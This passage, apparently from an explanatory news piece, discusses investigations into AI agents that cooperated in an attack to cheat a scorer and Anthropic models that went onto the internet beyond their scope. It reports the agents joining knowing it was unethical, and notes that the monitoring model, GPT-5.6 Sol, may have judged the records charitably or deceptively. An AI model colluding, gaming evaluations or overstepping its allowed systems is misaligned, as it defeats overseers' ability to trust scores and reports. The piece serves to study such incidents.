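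The agents did not think the attack was permitted, either. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that it was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the shared effort to cheat and because they were inclined to help one another. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so a wish for a high individual score can't be the whole explanation. However, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and they may have mistaken messages from other agents for legitimate instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility.

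Their findings about the agents' reasoning rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read about 1,300 very long records. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

A more direct test would rerun the agents in a sealed environment with one sentence of the prompt changed. Anthropic could tell its models truthfully which systems are real, and OpenAI could tell its agents how the scorer works. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but that is a prediction. The investigators of the OpenAI incident had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers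 couldn't query it either.
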